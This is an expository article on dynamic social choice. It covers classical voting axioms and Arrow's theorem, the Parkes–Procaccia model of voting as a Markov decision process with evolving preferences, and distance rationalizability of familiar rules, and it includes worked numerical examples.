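# Dynamic social choice: collective decisions when preferences change over time

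## Social choice with fixed preferences, and what changes when preferences move

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. It covers elections, committee votes and the ranking of public projects. Theorists state mathematically what a good procedure would have to do, then work out which procedures, if any, do it. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in eighteenth-century France, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form around 1950. Nearly all of the classical theory takes people's preferences as given and ends its analysis once the procedure has combined them into a result.

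Dynamic social choice studies how groups make repeated decisions while their members' preferences change, sometimes because of earlier decisions. *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, by Parkes and Procaccia, uses the American online advocacy group MoveOn as its running example. A handful of staff pick a cause on behalf of more than five million members, the campaign for that cause changes what the members care about, and the staff then pick the next one. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, by Kulkarni and Neth (2020), addresses the same problem, motivated by automated systems that make choices for groups over time.

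### Profiles, voting rules and axioms

Suppose that the five members of a club must choose among three outings, a, b and c, and that they rank them as follows.

| | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | a | b |
| Second choice | b | c |
| Third choice | c | a |

This table is a preference profile, a list of every voter's preferences at one moment. A voting rule is a function that picks one winning alternative for every possible profile. Three alternatives allow six strict rankings, so five voters can produce 6⁵ = 7,776 profiles.

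Plurality rule counts first choices and elects a, by three votes to two. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Option a gets 6 points, b gets 3 + 4 = 7 and c gets 2, so b wins. Both rules look reasonable but choose different winners, so theorists compare rules by axioms, which are properties they require a rule to have across all profiles.

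Pareto optimality requires that a rule never choose an option if there is another option that every voter prefers. All five members prefer b to c, so c must not win. The axiom does not determine the choice between a and b.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. In the example above, a beats both b and c by 3–2, so it is the Condorcet winner even though it did not win the Borda count. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. If three voters hold the rankings abc, bca and cab, majorities of two to one prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

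Anonymity means that the result depends on how many voters hold each ranking, not on who they are. If voters 1 and 5 swap rankings, an anonymous rule must give the same winner as before. Nondictatorship is weaker because it rules out only a voter whose favourite wins at every profile. Before the swap, plurality elects voter 1's favourite, a, but that alone does not make voter 1 a dictator. After the swap, voter 1's favourite is b and plurality still elects a, so voter 1 is not a dictator.

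Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how the voters rank those two. The Borda count violates this. Suppose voters 4 and 5 lower their opinion of c and now rank b first, a second and c third. No voter has changed how they rank a against b, yet the Borda scores become 8 for a, 7 for b and 0 for c, which reverses the group's ranking of a and b. Arrow defended the axiom in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 paper that launched the modern theory, with an example of an election in which a candidate drops out. Every voter ranks that candidate below the winner, but under a Borda-style count the departure still turns the win into a tie.

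Arrow's theorem concerns rules that produce a whole group ranking rather than a single winner. Suppose there are at least three options and a rule turns every possible profile into a group ranking without cycles. If the rule also satisfies independence and ranks one option above another whenever every voter does, it is a dictatorship.

Pairwise majority voting is not dictatorial, but it does not always produce a ranking, as the cycle above shows. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates independence. In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, List (2017) draws the practical conclusion that no single rule is best everywhere, and that choosing one means trading some of these properties against others.

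### Where the classical theory holds preferences still

A theory with 7,776 profiles can still be a theory of fixed preferences, because only one profile turns out to be the real one, and the others are not earlier or later stages in a history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes profiles as possible worlds in which the same people have different tastes and values about the same alternatives. Arrow wanted a rule that the group could adopt before anyone knew its members' preferences, so the rule had to cover every profile.

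Arrow expected groups to choose repeatedly. In his 1950 paper, the available options vary from one occasion to the next. He modeled the community on a consumer whose wants stay constant while prices change, so it ranks the options once and then takes the highest-ranked one available each time. The set of people also stays fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that majority rule for two people and majority rule for three are, strictly, different mathematical objects.

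In 1952 Ian Little, an early critic of this framework, argued that if tastes change, we may expect a new social ordering but have no reason to demand that it resemble the old one in any particular way. If the two profiles in the Borda example above are two possible answers to one survey, the flip looks like a defect, because c should not matter to a choice between a and b. If they are the club's preferences in March and in June, it is less clear what has gone wrong. The axiom is formally the same in both cases, since it does not refer to time, but the argument for it differs, and a theorist who wants consistency between March and June has to give a reason for it.

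The larger gap is that the classical framework does not explain how the club gets from one profile to the next. Kulkarni and Neth say that it usually treats preferences as static and unaffected by the planner's earlier decisions. In *Opinion Dynamics and Collective Decisions*, Lorenz and Neumann (2018) criticize social choice theory for usually leaving out how people form their preferences before a vote.

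### Four things that can change between two votes

Suppose the club's ballots in June differ from its ballots in March. There are four quite different explanations.

The voters may change from one decision to the next. Parkes and Procaccia distinguish their work from the literature on this case. One well-known axiom in that literature, a kind of solidarity, requires that when somebody joins or leaves, the other members all gain or all lose.

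Voters may change their tactics while their preferences stay the same. In the original profile, b wins under the Borda count. If voters 1, 2 and 3 write a, c, b on their ballots instead of a, b, c, the scores become 6 for a, 5 for c and 4 for b, so their favourite, a, wins. *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) describes a more elaborate case, in which six voters with unchanging utilities respond to polls under plurality rule. The polls for the three candidates run 2–2–2, then 1–1–4, then 0–0–6. After the last poll, a voter whose favourite is the first candidate does best to return to voting for that candidate. An observer who saw only the polls might conclude that the voters' preferences were changing sharply.

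The preferences may have changed for reasons unrelated to the vote, such as age, weather or news (exogenous change), or because of what the club chose in March (endogenous change). *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which surveys how preferences change, cites early work in social psychology on endogenous change, which found that people often come to value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected option less.

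Preference change is endogenous if June's preferences would have been different had the club chosen differently in March, and exogenous otherwise. *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation* (2025) gives a formal version of this distinction, in which an adversary supplies a sequence of elections. An "oblivious" adversary fixes the whole sequence at the outset, while an "adaptive" one can respond to the committees the rule has already elected. The paper assumes an oblivious adversary.

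It is hard to tell from voting records whether past choices only revealed a hidden preference or also changed it. A club that picks b in March and again in June might have liked b all along, or might have acquired the taste by choosing it in March. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) draws this distinction. Behaviour depends on history in both cases, so a pattern in past votes does not show which one occurred.

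Only exogenous and endogenous changes in preferences belong to dynamic social choice in the sense of Parkes and Procaccia. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because a decision can also change who votes. Suppose the club picks b and two of the three supporters of a resign. One voter with the ranking abc and two with bca remain, and b is now the Condorcet winner by 2–1 over a and 3–0 over c. Nobody has changed their mind, but the decision has made the profile more favourable to b, as persuasion would have. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) considers a related problem, in which a group can vote to replace its own voting rule.

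### The Markov decision process

Theorists mostly model decisions that change later preferences with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice from the mathematics of planning. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for taking each action in each state, and transition probabilities for moving between states after each action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so what the members wanted last year matters only through what they want now.

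Suppose the club chooses between a and b every month and is always in one of two states. In the split state, three members prefer a and two prefer b. In the united state, all five prefer b. The reward is the number of members who get their favourite. Once the three supporters of a have tried b, there is a 50% chance that they all switch to preferring b together.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
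| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split | a | 3 | Split |
| Split | b | 2 | United with probability 0.5, otherwise split |
| United | a | 0 | Split |
| United | b | 5 | United |

A policy says which action to take in each state. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the next round counts relative to this one; take γ = 0.9. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total of all rewards from that state onwards, with each month counting nine tenths as much as the month before. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, breaks that endless sum into this month's reward and the value of wherever the club lands next:

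V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × V(s′)

In this equation, π(s) is the action the policy picks in state s, R is the reward, P is the transition probability, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. A fixed policy gives one linear equation per state, so a two-state case can be solved by hand. *Linking PageRank, Time Reversal, and Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that these equations have exactly one solution.

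Following the majority means choosing a when the club is split and b when it is united. Under this policy, a split club stays split, so V(split) = 3 + 0.9 × V(split), which gives V(split) = 30. Likewise, V(united) = 5 + 0.9 × V(united), which gives V(united) = 50.

Now take the policy of always choosing b. V(united) is still 50. For the split state,

V(split) = 2 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × V(split)) = 24.5 + 0.45 × V(split)

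and so V(split) = 24.5 / 0.55, or about 44.5. From a split start, overruling the majority is worth far more than following it. The discount factor matters a great deal to this. At γ = 0.5 both policies are worth exactly 6 from the split state, and below that the majority policy wins.

The best policy satisfies a version of the Bellman equation in which the planner (whoever applies the policy) picks the action with the highest total in every state. Always choosing b meets this condition at γ = 0.9. In the split state, choosing a for one month and then returning to b would be worth 3 + 0.9 × 44.5, or about 43.1, compared with 44.5 for always choosing b. In the united state, choosing a for one month would be worth about 40.1, compared with 50.

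The same club also shows why it matters whether change is exogenous or endogenous. Suppose the supporters of a have an even chance each month of switching to b, whatever the club does, and that a united club stays united. Choosing b in the split state is still worth 44.5, but choosing a is now worth (3 + 22.5) / 0.55, or about 46.4, so the majority policy is best. In general, if the action has no effect on the transition probabilities, the future term is the same for every action, and the planner loses nothing by choosing the action with the largest immediate reward.

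The figure of 44.5 does not prove that the club should overrule its majority, because it depends on the reward function chosen beforehand. Much of the gain comes from changing three people's preference from a to b, and this reward function counts a satisfied convert the same as a member who got what they originally wanted.

### Which causal link each model adds

In the classical theory, preferences determine the decision, and nothing in the model changes the preferences. Dynamic models differ mainly in what they assume changes preferences.

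In some models, preferences change from one vote to the next, regardless of earlier decisions. The rule must work with whatever preferences voters have at each vote, as it would against an oblivious adversary, which chooses the sequence of inputs without seeing the rule's decisions.

Other models let voters influence one another's preferences, which is the subject of opinion dynamics. Most of that work treats opinions as numbers, but *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (2026) models how whole rankings change, and people's final rankings need not match anyone's initial ranking. List discusses the democratic counterpart, in which members first deliberate and then vote. Such changes in preferences are exogenous to the vote unless the members are discussing the previous result.

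The change in preferences is endogenous when the result of a vote causes it, whether or not anyone planned it. For example, the members may try b and like it, or they may warm to b after seeing that it won.

An arrow from planner to voter adds a decision-maker who knows the transition probabilities and picks today's option partly for the preferences it will produce. Always choosing b is a simple example, and the social choice MDP, whose states are full preference profiles, is the general case. The members' psychology can be identical in the last two kinds of model, which differ in whether whoever makes the decision takes that psychology into account.

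## Voting as a Markov decision process

The two-state club was a simplification in which the three supporters of *a* always changed their minds together, and it included only two of the many profiles that five members can produce. Parkes and Procaccia built the full version, the social choice MDP. They presented it in seminars at twelve institutions between September 2010 and June 2011 and published it in 2013. By then, Boutilier and Procaccia had built on it in *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability*.

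### States, actions and transitions

The states of a social choice MDP are the preference profiles, and the actions are the alternatives. Each round, the planner picks one alternative, and every voter then either keeps their ranking or moves to another. Voter i has a transition model, Pᵢ, which gives the probability of each new ranking, given the voter's current ranking and the alternative that has just won. Given the winner, voters move independently of one another. The probability that profile s turns into profile s′ after the group chooses a is therefore a product with one factor per voter:

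P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s′(1) | s(1), a) × P₂(s′(2) | s(2), a) × … × Pₙ(s′(n) | s(n), a)

Here s(i) is voter i's ranking in profile s. Suppose the club picks b, and each of the three supporters of a then independently has a 50% chance of switching to b. The chance that all three switch is 0.5³, or 1/8, and the chance that none does is also 1/8. In the other three quarters of cases, one or two switch, which produces a profile that the two-state version left out.

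Independence is a strong assumption because it rules out one member persuading another between votes. Members can still change their minds together, since they all respond to the same winner.

In the MoveOn example, the staff would sort members by features such as "moderate" or "progressive" and assign a transition model to each combination of features. Members with the same transition model have the same type. A type describes how members' preferences change, so two moderates can hold opposite rankings today as long as they have the same probabilities of moving from any given ranking after any given campaign.

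A deterministic, stationary policy always assigns the same alternative to a given state. The central idea of the model is that such a policy is a voting rule, since the states are profiles. With three voters and two alternatives, there are eight profiles and so 2⁸ = 256 voting rules, including majority rule, three dictatorships and the rule that always picks a. Solving the MDP means finding the best of these rules.

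Parkes and Procaccia exclude policies that choose by lottery, because the axioms they want to impose apply to rules that pick a definite winner. In an ordinary MDP, this exclusion doesn't reduce the best achievable reward, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. Once a planner adds constraints, however, a lottery can do better than any deterministic policy.

### What the planner is rewarded for

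Classical social choice has no counterpart to the reward function. Parkes and Procaccia give two examples of reward functions. In one, the designer has a favourite alternative and receives a reward of 1 whenever the group selects it and 0 otherwise. In the other, the designer receives a reward of 1 when a Condorcet winner exists and the group selects it. They find the second natural for MoveOn, since a campaign is stronger with millions of people united behind it.

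A designer with a favourite alternative always picks it, whatever the members want, unless an axiom forbids this, but a designer rewarded for consensus has to plan ahead. For example, the cyclic profile abc, bca, cab has no Condorcet winner, so every choice gives no immediate reward. The designer then chooses solely for the effect on the next profile.

Neither reward directly measures the members' satisfaction. In the model, the designer's objective is separate from the members' preferences, and the axioms are meant to protect the members when the two conflict.

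### From profiles to counts

Voters can rank m alternatives in m! ways, so n voters can produce (m!)ⁿ profiles. Ten voters and three alternatives give 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 states, and each extra voter multiplies the number by six.

Most of these states are redundant. If voters of the same type swap rankings, the planner's decision problem doesn't change, so the planner only needs to know how many voters of each type hold each ranking. Parkes and Procaccia illustrate this with three voters and two options, x and y. Voters 1 and 2 share a type, and voter 3 has a different one. In the profile xyy, voter 1 ranks x first and the other two rank y first. When x wins, voters 1 and 2 always switch to the option they currently rank second. If voter 3 ranks y first when x wins, voter 3 switches to x with probability 0.5.

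From xyy, a win for x leads to yxx or yxy with equal probability. From yxy, it leads to xyx or xyy. These are different profiles, but yxx and xyx differ only in which of voters 1 and 2 supports x. The probability of landing in one of those two is 0.5 from either starting point. The planner can therefore treat xyy and yxy as one state, and xyx and yxx as another. The eight profiles form six classes:

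{xxx}, {xxy}, {xyx, yxx}, {xyy, yxy}, {yyx}, {yyy}

The profiles xyy and yyx belong in separate classes, even though each has exactly one supporter of x. After x wins, voters 1 and 2 both support x if the group started from yyx, but only one of them does if it started from xyy.

Zinkevich and Balch (2001), in *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications*, gave the general result behind this. A planner can merge states into classes if, under every action, all states in a class earn the same reward and have the same probability of moving into each class. Some optimal policy then treats the states in each class alike, and the planner can find it by solving the smaller MDP. The transition condition holds when the states in a class differ only by voters of the same type swapping rankings. The reward condition also holds if the reward is anonymous, meaning that it does not depend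 on who holds which ranking. Both sample rewards are anonymous.

For ten voters of one type and three options, a class is a list of six counts that add up to ten. There are C(15, 5) = 3,003 such lists, about 20,000 times fewer than the 60 million profiles. Classes range in size from one profile, when all ten voters share the same ranking, to 226,800 profiles, when the counts are 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1.

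The saving also depends on how many types there are. For the same ten voters and three options:

| Types | Classes |
| --- | --- |
| One type of ten voters | 3,003 |
| Two types of five | 63,504 |
| Five types of two | 4,084,101 |
| Ten types of one | 60,466,176 |

If every voter has their own transition model, there is no saving. With k types, Parkes and Procaccia bound the number of classes by (n + 1) raised to the power k × m!. They note that the bound is far from tight. For ten voters of one type, it gives 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, when the actual number is 3,003. The bound is still enough to prove their theorem that, if the number of options and the number of types are fixed and the reward is anonymous, the time needed to find an optimal policy grows only polynomially with the number of voters.

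The merging also helps to satisfy the anonymity axiom. When all voters share a type, the resulting policy depends only on how many hold each ranking, so it is an anonymous voting rule. With several types, it is anonymous only within each type. In the three-voter example, the optimal policy might choose x at xyy and y at yyx, although these states differ only in who cast which ballot. The planner has a reason to do this because the two types respond differently to the result.

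### Polynomial is still too large for MoveOn

Parkes and Procaccia defend their assumptions by pointing to MoveOn, which would have few causes and few types. The theorem applies there, but even a few causes can produce too many classes to list. With five million members, one type and two causes, there are 5,000,001 classes, which a computer can handle. A third cause raises the number to about 2.6 × 10³¹, which no computer could list. With one type, the number of classes grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of voters when there are three causes, and as the 23rd power when there are four.

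Later work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to control many interacting agents, ran into the same problem. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Global Decision Making*, Anand and Qu (2024) study one decision-maker whose actions affect many similar agents, as when a utility manages electricity demand. They also replace the list of individual states with the share of agents in each state, but the resulting table can still be too large to store. The decision-maker therefore draws k agents at random, solves the problem as if only k agents existed, and then draws a fresh sample of k at every step to decide what to do. The gap between this policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, apart from error from estimating values by simulation.

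In *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024) extended the method to agents that also act for themselves and proved a bound that does not depend on the total number of agents. Both papers treat an agent's type as a permanent part of its state. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) considers a decision-maker who can observe only k of the agents, like an organization that can survey only some of its members.

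With one type and three options, sampling ten members reduces the voting problem to 3,003 classes, whether the organization has a thousand members or five million. Halving the error bound requires a sample four times as large, and 40 members give 1,221,759 classes, which is still feasible.

The method applies only to social choice MDPs whose reward consists of a part for the decision-maker and an average of separate parts for the agents. A reward for choosing the designer's favourite fits this form, as does one for the number of members who get their first choice. The Condorcet reward does not, because whether an option beats all others depends on the whole profile at once.

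Sampling also affects which axioms a policy satisfies. If all members prefer x to y, then so do all members of any sample, so a policy that respects Pareto optimality within its sample respects it for the whole group. But a sample's majority can differ from the group's. If 55% of a very large membership prefers x to y, a random sample of eleven has a majority for y about 37% of the time. A policy can therefore satisfy Condorcet consistency, which requires choosing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, within every sample and still violate it for the whole group.

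### Axioms that strike out actions

An optimal policy may be a terrible voting rule, for example if the designer has a favourite. Parkes and Procaccia therefore look for the best policy among those that satisfy a chosen axiom. How hard this policy is to find depends on whether the axiom is local.

An axiom is local if the planner can impose it by removing the forbidden choices at each profile, without checking what the policy does at other profiles. Three familiar axioms are local. Pareto optimality rules out y at every profile where all voters prefer some x to y. Condorcet consistency rules out everything except the Condorcet winner at every profile that has one. Unanimity rules out everything except a at every profile where all voters rank a first. None of the three depends on voters' names, so each rules out the same choices at every profile in a class, and the reduction to counts still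 works.

The planner solves the restricted problem by giving each forbidden choice a reward of minus infinity and proceeding as before. The running time stays polynomial in the number of voters. To impose several local axioms together, the planner rules out every choice that at least one of them forbids.

A small example shows how much reward a designer can lose by imposing an axiom. Three members of the same type choose between a and b, the designer receives a reward of 1 each time a wins, and γ = 0.9. When a wins, nobody changes their mind. When b wins, each supporter of b switches to a with probability 1/2, feeling that b has had its turn. The eight profiles reduce to four states, one for each possible number of members who support a.

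| Supporters of a | Value with no axiom | Value under unanimity | Value under Condorcet consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 8.87 | 8.38 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8.71 |
| 2 or 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without an axiom, the designer always chooses a and earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Under unanimity, the designer must choose b when all three members want it. That earns nothing in the first month, but the chance that all three still support b afterwards is only 1/8. Once one of them has moved, the designer can choose a forever. The value V of starting with no supporters of a therefore satisfies V = 0.9 × (V/8 + 10 × 7/8), which gives 8.87.

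Condorcet consistency is stricter because it also forces b when only one member supports a, so the designer has to wait for a majority to support a. Starting from one supporter, the chance of still lacking a majority next month is 1/4, so the value W satisfies W = 0.9 × (W/4 + 10 × 3/4), which gives W ≈ 8.71.

A finite penalty of 10 for each forbidden choice is enough here. The best possible future is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 today, so a forbidden choice leaves the designer with at most −1, which is worse than any permitted policy.

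In this example, the policy that is best under unanimity is best from all four starting points. This is true of local axioms generally, because restricting what the planner may do at each profile produces another ordinary MDP, which always has a single policy that is optimal from every state.

These axioms may not be desirable at every profile. Kulkarni and Neth, for instance, impose their axioms on the reward function and doubt that each decision should have to be Pareto optimal.

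### Axioms that tie profiles together

Other axioms restrict the rule as a whole. Ontoness requires that every alternative win at some profile, and nondictatorship requires that each voter's favourite lose at some profile. Neither lets the planner rule out an alternative at a particular profile in advance. For example, under ontoness the planner can choose a at one profile as long as b and c each win at some other profile.

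Parkes and Procaccia equate their local axioms with what the older social choice literature calls intraprofile conditions. In *What's in an axiom?*, Endriss (2024) suggests that Peter Fishburn may have been the first to separate these from interprofile conditions. Endriss lists Pareto and Condorcet as intraprofile conditions, and anonymity and monotonicity as interprofile conditions. Monotonicity means that moving an option up in voters' rankings never makes it lose. Endriss observes that anonymity concerns every profile but does not determine the outcome at any of them.

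Nondictatorship is hard to check one profile at a time, even if each check can also look at related profiles, such as those that result when some voters leave. *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* (2021) fits fourteen common axioms into this looser scheme and lists only nondictatorship as not fitting, because the profile at which a voter's favourite loses could be any profile, not just a related one.

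Under these axioms, the best policy can also depend on where the group starts. Parkes and Procaccia show this with a designer who has a favourite, a, and voters whose next profile is equally likely to be any profile, whatever the group chooses. Suppose there are three voters and two options, which gives eight profiles, and γ = 0.9. Ontoness requires the designer to give up a in at least one profile, and the designer does best by giving it up in exactly one. The expected reward is then 7/8 in each later month, with a present value of 0.9 × 0.875 / 0.1 = 7.875. The first month adds 1 if the designer has kept a at the starting profile and nothing otherwise.

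The best onto policy is therefore worth 8.875, and it gives up *a* at some profile other than the starting one, no matter which. No single onto policy is worth 8.875 from all eight profiles, because each must give up *a* at some profile. Local axioms don't create this trade-off, because the choice at one profile doesn't affect which choices are allowed at another. For nonlocal axioms, Parkes and Procaccia take the starting profile as known and look for the best policy from there. They consider this reasonable for MoveOn, which could ask its members for their current preferences.

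### Carving out a profile

The obvious way to impose ontoness is to guess, for each option, a profile at which it wins. The planner fixes these winners, solves the resulting MDP, and repeats this for every possible guess.

Merging profiles causes a problem here. Suppose three voters share a type and the planner wants b to win at aab, where voters 1 and 2 support a and voter 3 supports b. That profile is in the same class as aba and baa, so a policy based on counts must choose b at all three. The planner could therefore give up more than the axiom requires.

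Parkes and Procaccia solve this with a procedure they call Carve-Out, which splits each existing group of voters by their rankings in the profile the planner wants to single out. For aab, it splits the three voters into {1, 2} and {3}. The planner then counts the supporters of a separately in each group. The counts are 2 and 0 in aab, but 1 and 1 in aba and baa, so aab is alone in its class.

This always works because every new group in the chosen profile is unanimous. In any other profile, at least one voter has a different ranking, so that voter's group either disagrees or agrees on something else, which changes the counts.

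The growth in the number of classes is a larger problem. Parkes and Procaccia give an example with three options and ten voters, who start in groups of 4, 4 and 2. Separating out one profile splits the voters into groups of 2, 2, 3, 1, 1 and 1, which raises the number of classes from 333,396 to 5,334,336. Separating out more profiles could eventually put every voter in a group of one, making each of the 60 million profiles its own class again.

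To find the best onto policy, the planner uses the procedure once for each option. The planner first takes one profile from each class as a candidate for where a will win, and carves it out. For each candidate, the planner then takes one profile from each of the new, smaller classes as a candidate for where b will win, carves it out, and so on. After the last option, the planner solves the MDP with all the chosen winners fixed and records its value at the starting profile. The policy with the highest recorded value is the best onto policy. Trying one profile per class is enough, because choosing a different one would only relabel voters of the same type.

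With a fixed number of options, the planner carves a fixed number of times, so the running time is still polynomial in the number of voters. But this guarantee is very weak in practice, because each carving can multiply the number of groups by up to m!. With three options and one type, the worst-case bound is 216 groups, and the bound on classes becomes (n + 1) to the power 1,296. The published version describes the result on nonlocal axioms as a proof of concept and the result on local axioms as far more important.

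### Ruling out dictators

Nondictatorship requires a more efficient search because it involves n possible dictators rather than just m options. To rule out a dictator, the planner fixes a profile at which that voter's favourite loses. Doing this separately for each voter could require splitting the voters n times, which would leave each one in a group of one.

The planner can rule out many voters at once. At a profile where half the voters rank x first and half rank y first, fixing x as the winner rules out everyone who prefers y. Repeating this takes only about log₂ n rounds, but that is still too many, because even if each round only doubles the number of groups, there are n groups by the end.

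Parkes and Procaccia avoid most of the carving by ruling out whole types. They choose a profile in which all voters of one type share a ranking with x on top, and all other voters share a ranking with y on top. Every type is unanimous in this profile, so it is already alone in its class and needs no carving. The search then follows up to three branches:

- If y wins there, no voter of the chosen type is a dictator, and the search continues with the remaining types.
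- If x wins there, no voter outside the chosen type is a dictator.
- If some other option wins there, nobody is a dictator, and the planner can solve the MDP at once.

The branches together cover every possible winner at the profile, so the search cannot miss the best policy. It continues until at most one type could still contain a dictator.

If that type has two or more members, none of them can be a dictator, so nothing more needs to be done. Suppose voter 1 were a dictator and voter 2 had the same type. If they have different favourites and swap rankings, a policy based on counts must choose the same winner as before. But voter 1's favourite has changed, so the winner would also have to change, which is a contradiction.

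If the remaining type has only one member, the planner uses brute force. For each class, the planner picks one profile, separates it from the rest of the class, rules out that member's favourite alternative at that profile, and solves the resulting MDP. The best of these solutions is the answer for that branch.

In the three-voter figure, the search could begin at xxy. If x wins there, voter 3 is not a dictator, and neither voter 1 nor voter 2 can be one because they share a type, so a single solution is enough. If y wins there, only voter 3 could still be a dictator, and the planner tries each of the six classes in turn. One class fails immediately because it would require ruling out y at xxy, where y has to win. The planner therefore solves six problems, one for x and five for y, whichever policy turns out best.

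The argument about swapped rankings also implies that society can often require nondictatorship without ending up with a worse policy. If every type has at least two members, the ordinary optimal policy based on counts is already nondictatorial. The axiom matters only when one member's preferences change in a way that no one else's do.

Even then, the protection is weak. Parkes and Procaccia apply nonlocal axioms to all profiles, including those the group can never reach. They point out that a policy can count as nondictatorial while one voter's favourite wins at every profile that occurs. Ontoness has the same weakness. In the earlier example where nobody changes their mind after a win for a, a designer who starts with two supporters of a can choose b at the profile bbb and a everywhere else. The rule is onto, but the group never reaches bbb, so b never wins. They leave open the problem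 of finding the best policy that is nondictatorial over the reachable profiles.

So does finding the best policy under most other nonlocal axioms, including monotonicity, anonymity across types, and neutrality (treating all alternatives alike). A planner can avoid some of these problems by searching a smaller family of rules. Scoring rules, such as plurality and the Borda count, give each option a fixed number of points for each position in a voter's ranking. For a fixed number of options, the number of scoring rules that can produce different winners grows polynomially with the number of voters, so Parkes and Procaccia suggest trying them all.

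### What the model leaves out

The number of options has to be small. With ten voters of one type, there are 3,003 classes for three options, about 93 million for four, and about 246 trillion for five. Some methods handle large MDPs by approximating the value function with a sum of simpler functions, each depending on a few voters, but Parkes and Procaccia say these methods do not combine well with axioms such as ontoness, which link all the voters.

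The voters and options also have to stay the same. Parkes and Procaccia think the restriction on voters is mild for MoveOn, since members come and go but the proportions of the types stay similar. The restriction on options is more serious, so they propose treating broad issues as the options. The environment or human rights can stay on the ballot for decades while particular campaigns and candidates change.

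Voters in the model respond only to the winner. *Modelling Evolving Voting Behaviour on Internet Platforms* (Raje, Singh and Mohan, 2016) proposed an extension in which each voter also sees some of the other votes and forms beliefs about the rest. With three options, a voter who sees the rankings of four named people can make 6⁴ = 1,296 different observations. If the voter sees the four rankings without the names, as with anonymous product ratings, there are only 126. This works in the same way as the reduction to counts, but it applies to each voter separately, and the possibilities still multiply across voters.

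The model's state also leaves out past winners. Suppose members tire of a cause after three campaigns in a row. The current profile does not show how many campaigns there have been, so the planner would have to add the last three winners to the state. With three options, this increases the number of classes from 3,003 to 81,081, which is manageable. The conceptual problem is larger, because a policy would then depend on both the ballots and the record, and the same ballots could produce different winners in different months. The policy would no longer be a voting rule in the usual sense, and Parkes and Procaccia note that the classical axioms would need adapting.

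Finally, the algorithms take the transition models as given. Boutilier and Procaccia warn that these may be difficult or even impossible to obtain, which is a problem of measuring preference change. Parkes and Procaccia reply that even a rough division of members into a few types would improve on what organizations like MoveOn do now, but they offer no data or simulation to support this. The accuracy the planner needs depends on the case. In the two-state club, starting from a split, always choosing b is better than following the majority if the monthly chance of persuading a's supporters is above 1/18 (about 5.6%), and worse if it is below. A rough estimate is therefore enough if the planner is sure the chance is near 50%, but not if it could be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

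## Familiar voting rules as ways of steering a group towards agreement

Parkes and Procaccia start with voters' transition models and look for the best voting rule. Boutilier and Procaccia instead start with a rule that people already use, such as plurality or the Borda count, and build a social choice MDP in which that rule is the optimal policy. They don't need data on how real voters change their minds, because they want to interpret the rule rather than discover a new one. They connect the rule to the MDP through an older idea called distance rationalizability.

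### The nearest unanimous profile

If every voter ranks the same option first, that option should win. Distance rationalizability extends this principle to cases without a shared favourite by picking the option that would become everyone's favourite after the smallest change to the ballots. Elkind and Slinko (2016), in *Rationalizations of Voting Rules* (*Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, eds. Brandt, Conitzer et al., 2016), trace this approach to an 1876 proposal by Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll.

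The winner depends on how change is measured. In the club, three members rank the options abc and two rank them bca. One measure counts the ballots that have to change, regardless of how much each changes. Another counts swaps of neighbouring options, so turning bca into abc takes two swaps (bca, bac, abc).

| Option | Ballots to change | Adjacent swaps needed | Borda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
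| a | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| c | 5 | 8 | 2 |

Counting changed ballots gives plurality rule. If k of n voters rank an option first, the other n − k ballots have to change, so the option with the most first places needs the fewest changes. Counting adjacent swaps gives the Borda count, because each swap needed to move an option to the top of a ballot is one point the option did not get from that ballot. Five voters can give an option at most 10 points, so each Borda score in the table is 10 minus the number of swaps. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, in *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, credit the plurality result to Nitzan (1981) and the Borda result to Farkas and Nitzan (1979).

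The winner also depends on how agreement is defined. Dodgson's rule counts the adjacent swaps needed to make an option the Condorcet winner. Option a is already the Condorcet winner, so it wins with no swaps. Kemeny's rule counts the swaps needed to give all voters the same complete ranking. The ranking abc needs the fewest swaps, four, so a wins again. With the same measure of change, the club chooses b if agreement means a shared favourite, and a under the other two definitions.

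### Why the distance needs restrictions

A theorist who can choose any distance can rationalize any rule that elects a unanimous favourite whenever there is one. Let the distance between two different profiles be 1 if one of them is unanimous and the rule picks its favourite at the other, and 2 otherwise. This satisfies the triangle inequality, which requires that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, because any detour has length at least 1 + 1 = 2 and no direct route is longer than 2. The nearest unanimous profile then always has the rule's winner as its favourite.

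This is circular, since the definition of the distance includes the rule it is supposed to explain. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) raises the same objection to a similar distance, which measures how much the outcomes of two elections differ without accounting for differences between the elections themselves.

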